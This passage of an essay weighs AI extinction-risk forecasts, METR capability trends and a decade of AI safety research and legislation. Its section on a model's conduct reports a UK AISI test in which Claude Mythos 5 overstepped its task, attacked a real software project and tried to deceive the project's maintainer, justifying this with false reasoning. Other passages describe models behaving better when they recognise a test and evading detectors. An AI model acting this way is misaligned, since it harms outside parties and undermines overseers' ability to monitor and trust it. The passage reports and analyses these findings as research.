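Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Kestin and Soares put nearly the same risk question to the audience at Soares's Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate was already between 40% and 60% and rose to between 60% and 80%. They had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their version of the question asked them to assume that AI companies would face little interference. Nine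 of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered theirs.

### Newer expert panels

The institute's newer panels cover narrower questions. In 2025 it asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. With stronger safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA, the figure fell to 0.4%.

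These forecasts concern disasters far smaller than extinction, but they make the ranking harder to interpret. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, a forecaster could count the deaths under AI or under engineered pandemics. Ord's figure for AI mainly covers systems that seize control for themselves, so most of this danger would fall under pandemics in his table, even though work on AI safety might prevent some of it.

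The median date for AGI in the institute's 2026 panel on timelines was 2050. Such forecasts of AI capabilities help estimate the first half of Ord's calculation, the chance that such AI arrives, but not the chance that it turns out badly.

### Evidence from measurements

METR provides some of the best measurements of how quickly AI is improving. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold each year, so the current maximum of about 27 hours would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

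The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data using different ways to estimate how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

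Most of these tasks are in software and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

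An AI would probably need good judgement to take over the world, or even to run a research programme by itself. METR's results are therefore strong evidence that AI is becoming much more capable, and some evidence that dangerous systems could arrive sooner than many forecasters assumed, but they do not show what such systems would try to do.

### Evidence from a model's conduct

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more relevant to how AI systems behave. In July 2026 the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a real software project and deceive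 the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. According to the institute's incident report, the public does not get models under these conditions. The report also describes how security monitoring flagged unusual traffic and UK AISI staff began investigating within minutes and stopped the tests.

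Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation to find out why it happened (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave bad reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though less of it.

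This is a real example of an AI that can identify a harmful action and take it anyway, so Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, in which the model rejected a monstrous way to cure cancer, is less reassuring. The example also partly answers his complaint that the known cases of misalignment involve very simple systems. But Mythos 5 was pursuing the task it had been given, the reports do not describe it as seeking lasting power, and people stopped it quickly. The nine runs in 43 are not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, let alone of the chance of a catastrophe.

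The model's bad reasons matter for monitoring. Developers check models partly by reading their reasoning, and Ord calls this ability an extraordinary safety advantage. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring may be harder if a model justifies its actions with false claims. In the institute's later tests, newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested. They may be safer, or only better at recognizing a test.

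### How much weight the probabilities can bear

Nobody has, or could build, a track record in predicting human extinction. Weather forecasters learn whether it rained on the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain, but extinction forecasters never get that feedback. A good record on other questions is an imperfect substitute, as the tournament showed.

Very small estimates need care. One critic of Ord used past war deaths and a model of nuclear winter to estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion a year, almost a million times lower than Ord's figure. But anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that Ord's figure is right should put the risk more than 8,000 times higher than the critic does. The critic replies that a model whose predictions differ greatly from the historical record may deserve less weight than that. Ten of 161 forecasters in the tournament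 put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at exactly zero.

The estimates also cover different outcomes. Ord's figure includes permanent AI takeovers that leave millions of people alive, which would not count as extinction in the tournament. This difference and his slightly longer period explain some of the gap between his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing dangers of very different sizes, such as AI and asteroids, but a ratio of three to one between AI and engineered pandemics is well within the likely error.

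### Whether AI still comes first for sceptics

Someone mainly concerned about extinction would rank AI above nuclear war and engineered pathogens even on the superforecasters' estimates. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, and 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens.

The ranking is much closer if we count only deaths among people now alive. If each catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, the superforecasters' median forecasts imply about 44 million expected deaths by 2100 from AI, 37 million from nuclear war and 7 million from engineered pathogens. If each kills a fifth instead, nuclear war ranks first, with 69 million expected deaths to AI's 58 million.

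A lower risk also makes it harder for AI safety to compete with causes such as malaria. If only people now alive count, $1 billion of AI safety work must lower the chance of extinction by about one in 32,000 to save as many lives as the same money spent on bednets. The table shows what share of the total risk that reduction would be under each estimate, treating each estimate as the chance that AI kills everyone.

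| Estimate | Risk from AI | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 0.03% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 0.06% |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | 3% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 0.8% |
| Median sceptic in the 2023 follow-up | 0.12% | 2.6% |

Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If they are right, AI safety does better than bednets on every estimate except the last.

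## What early safety work has achieved

People can now look back on more than a decade of AI safety work, although nobody can check directly whether $1 billion of it removes 1% of the risk from AI. In 2014 Ord advised leaving most direct research until later, and a year later Cotton-Barratt argued for doing more of it right away. Some of the research from those years now shapes the AI systems that a billion people use, and some has had almost no effect on them.

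### How the field has grown

The staff figures below come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the paper count from *Whose Safety?* (2026), and the spending figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff in technical safety | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) |
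| Full-time staff in policy, governance and advocacy | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) |
| Safety papers accepted at AI conferences | 34, or 0.5% of all papers (2020) | 1,282, or 6.4% (2025) |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field building | $168 million (2024) | over $1 billion (expected for 2026) |

The staff figures are rough. Their compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its website. The figures estimate how many people work at safety organisations, not how many work on safety. A member of one Berkeley research centre said it had about 18 technical safety staff, rather than the ten listed. A researcher at a Cambridge institute thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

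The field grew slowly until about 2020. More than three-quarters of the technical staff on the 2025 list work at organisations founded since 2021, so most of the field has no direct experience of the period when Ord and Cotton-Barratt were giving advice.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each large donor gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. The larger sum is only about 0.006% of US GDP. The forecasts also change a lot. An earlier 2026 edition forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, but by November that figure had fallen to $200 million.

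Money no longer seems to be the main constraint on safety work. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own growth depends mostly on hiring. It also thinks a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations take time to recruit and plan. This partly supports Ord's view that people should have built capacity early. It also suggests that people who saved money for this moment can't turn it into research as quickly as they expected.

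### Mathematics for idealised agents

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, was one of the few organisations working full-time on AI safety. Its researchers did not know how people would build advanced AI, so they studied the mathematics of what any highly rational agent would do. They assumed that this mathematics would apply to any design, and that developers would need it to build such an agent safely.

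One problem they worked on was how to make an agent that lets people switch it off. Its designers could remove its reason to resist by making it value being switched off exactly as much as carrying on. But the agent would then have no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any new agent it made. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal so far met all their requirements. MIRI researchers had more success in 2016 with logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, though it needs far too much computation to be practical.

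Developers do not use either result to train today's language models, but the vocabulary has lasted, and AI companies now discuss corrigibility when they explain how they want their models to behave. MIRI has turned to advocacy, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only three other groups in this area, with eight staff between them. Manifund reports that a fund for corrigibility research attracted more than 100 applicants to its first round in 2026 but gave eight of them a total of just $132,000.

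The researchers were preparing for machines unlike the ones developed later, which is the kind of loss Ord meant by nearsightedness. The loss was small, though, because MIRI's team had only about ten people. The work could still be useful if future systems pursue goals more single-mindedly than language models do.

### Learning from human feedback

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then about to join OpenAI, argued that people might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. If so, researchers may already have known roughly what it would look like, and had no good reason to wait for the exact design before working on safety. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reprints and reviews the essay.

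In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to train AI from human choices, without a formula for what people want. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot then trained to get high scores from that model. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

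Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that people can tell good behaviour from bad. It carried over well to language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Later that year the company used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

In early 2023, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had hoped to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, and that this was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. An early prototype in 2017 looked unpromising because the language models of the time were too weak. Starting early gave the researchers experience, but they had to wait for better models before they could do the most useful part of the work.

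RLHF has not solved alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If a model's work is too complex for people to judge, RLHF may reward work that only looks right. Christiano expected this difficulty from the start and saw RLHF as a basic step towards methods in which AI helps people judge such work.

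### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. The more ambitious of them assumed they could break a network down into parts that people understand. From about 2020 they found such parts in image models, such as units that respond to curves. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of internal features in one of its language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

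This work applies more directly to current systems than MIRI's did, because researchers can study each new model as it appears. It has some practical uses. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed the features linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

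Interpretability has also become a large part of the field. Of about 2,300 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and 27 were on the theory of idealised agents. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about a fifth of technical staff work on interpretability, but it counts everyone it lists at Anthropic as doing so.

People in the field disagree about whether all that effort was worth it. In a May 2026 thread on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that did not succeed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety lab, replied that the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks was "probably pretty bad" for the field, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. He wished they had settled sooner for practical tools or been more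 careful in what they said about their progress.

Reliability also remains a problem. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, describes methods that make wrong assumptions about a model's internal structure and detectors that models learn to evade. Developers can use such tools to find some problems but cannot yet rely on them to show that a model is safe.

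Shlegeris's objection is about what researchers could have achieved by doing other work, which is hard to measure. Those who spent years on interpretability might have developed better safety tests, or they might have taken ordinary jobs building stronger models.

### Building a governance field

The group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI started in 2017. Its founders assumed that governments would eventually want advice on advanced AI and would have few experts to ask. Their work was closer to capacity building than to research on a particular law. The centre now has around 40 staff. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

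Governments came to want experts in AI safety. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. Some of the field's ideas have also become law. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to write similar policies, and California and New York have since required large developers to publish theirs.

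This is probably the best evidence for Ord's advice. Training and institutions remained useful even though almost nobody in 2017 expected chatbots to be what got governments' attention. But having policies doesn't mean the policies are good, since a company can publish a safety framework with weak standards and follow it fully.

### Whether safety work sped up AI

RLHF may have done harm by making AI more useful. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, and Microsoft and Google then began to compete much harder. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the two-year-old GPT-3, and that people should therefore treat ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

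Christiano thinks RLHF research did more good than harm. He argues that simpler training on examples of good answers works nearly as well, and that other developers would have used RLHF before long. Holding it back might also have made later progress more sudden, because people would have underestimated what the models could do. His wild guess is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

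The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at perhaps $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2–5%. Another participant estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, losing four weeks of it leaves a 50% risk about 0.4 percentage points higher. RLHF was worth it only if it reduced the risk by more than that. The critic, however, suspected that money for frontier AI speeds up AI several times as much as other AI investment does, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT made the race between companies far worse.

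Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, provided some evidence on whether RLHF mattered commercially. It became notorious for threatening and insulting its users. One critic took this to show that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a viable product, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. If the critic is right, Christiano's claim that the alternatives work nearly as well looks too strong.

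Another commenter objected that if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they are to blame for the speed-up. The reply was that timing matters in both cases, because developing a method a year earlier brings forward both its benefits and its harms, which still have to be weighed against each other.

The charge that founders and funders worried about AI risk sped up AI is harder to test with numbers. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by helping to inspire OpenAI. Altman had reason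 to tease a critic, but the history is awkward for people who wanted AI to come slowly.

Their defenders reply that other people would have built these systems anyway. Google researchers with no particular interest in safety invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A safety-minded company can also study frontier models and set an example for its competitors, as Anthropic did with its 2023 policy. The defence works only if the company improves its competitors' behaviour more than it speeds up their work. In 2026 the heads of three leading labs were asking for a slowdown, which suggests that having worried people in charge did not prevent a race.

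These ties now also affect funding for safety work. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of Tallinn and of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, depends on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next increase in funding depended on two AI companies going public. Safety organisations may therefore lose funding if they support policies that would make those companies less valuable. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving has tried to limit this conflict of interest by giving the shares it buys in AI companies to a malaria charity by default.

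### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Laws raise a similar timing problem, because a proposal that comes too early might turn people against having such laws at all. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

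| Bill | Outcome | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | vetoed September 2024 | safety plans, shutdown ability, yearly audits from 2026, liability |
| California SB 53 | in force January 2026 | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
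| Illinois SB 315 | takes effect January 2027 | yearly independent audits from 2028 |

There is a good case that SB 1047 helped lead to SB 53. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to propose something better, and their 2025 report recommended more transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used the report to write SB 53, which kept the whistleblower protections but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. SB 1047 would have required them in California two years earlier.

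The bills also met organised resistance. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. That year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal. President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

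So far the resistance has weakened the laws more than it has stopped them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the fund as in dire straits by October 2026. The fund had reported no new donations in the previous quarter, while groups that support AI safety had become major campaign donors.

The sequence fits the view that an ambitious early bill makes a modest later one easier to pass, but it fits another explanation equally well. AI improved enormously between 2024 and 2026 and voters grew more worried about it, so states might have passed these laws without SB 1047. They might even have passed stronger ones, because companies would not already have organised against them. Legislators in other states all saw the fight in California, so no state can be used as a comparison to show what would have happened without it.

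### Growth or research

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, brought Ord's 2014 essay back to its front page. He asked readers whether the movement should have put more into community growth over the past decade at the expense of research. Only three people explained their votes. One, reluctant to question "a pretty marked success", agreed slightly. This voter thought the movement still had too few talented and powerful people, and had several times taken staff and money from projects that were helping it grow. Another wished it had recruited more in the way the School for Moral Ambition does, by persuading people to leave well-paid jobs for more useful ones. The third based her answer on her belief that people who expect AI very soon have too much influence on the discussion.

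These are opinions from people who chose to answer, so they are weak evidence about which policy would have worked better. The question may also separate research from growth too sharply, because early research brought people into the field and trained them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined Christiano's work on human feedback at OpenAI in 2017. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to a new research organisation that he leads. A reader of Ord's essay had predicted something like this in 2014, warning that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research.

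Nobody can rerun the decade with more recruiting and less research to see whether the movement chose well. The closest test is how much safety research people outside the movement do. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Either the early researchers persuaded others to take up the subject, or others took it up once they had powerful models to worry about. In the second case, much of the early work would have happened anyway, but later.

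*Whose Safety?* offers a partial comparison between research on AI safety and research on racial harm from AI. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share of conference papers grew 13-fold, while research on racial harm stayed mostly at three specialist ethics conferences. So mainstream researchers did not take up every worry about AI as the technology spread. Early funding and recruitment may explain why safety did so much better. But companies also have a commercial reason to want models that follow instructions, and that may have mattered more than anything the early safety researchers did.
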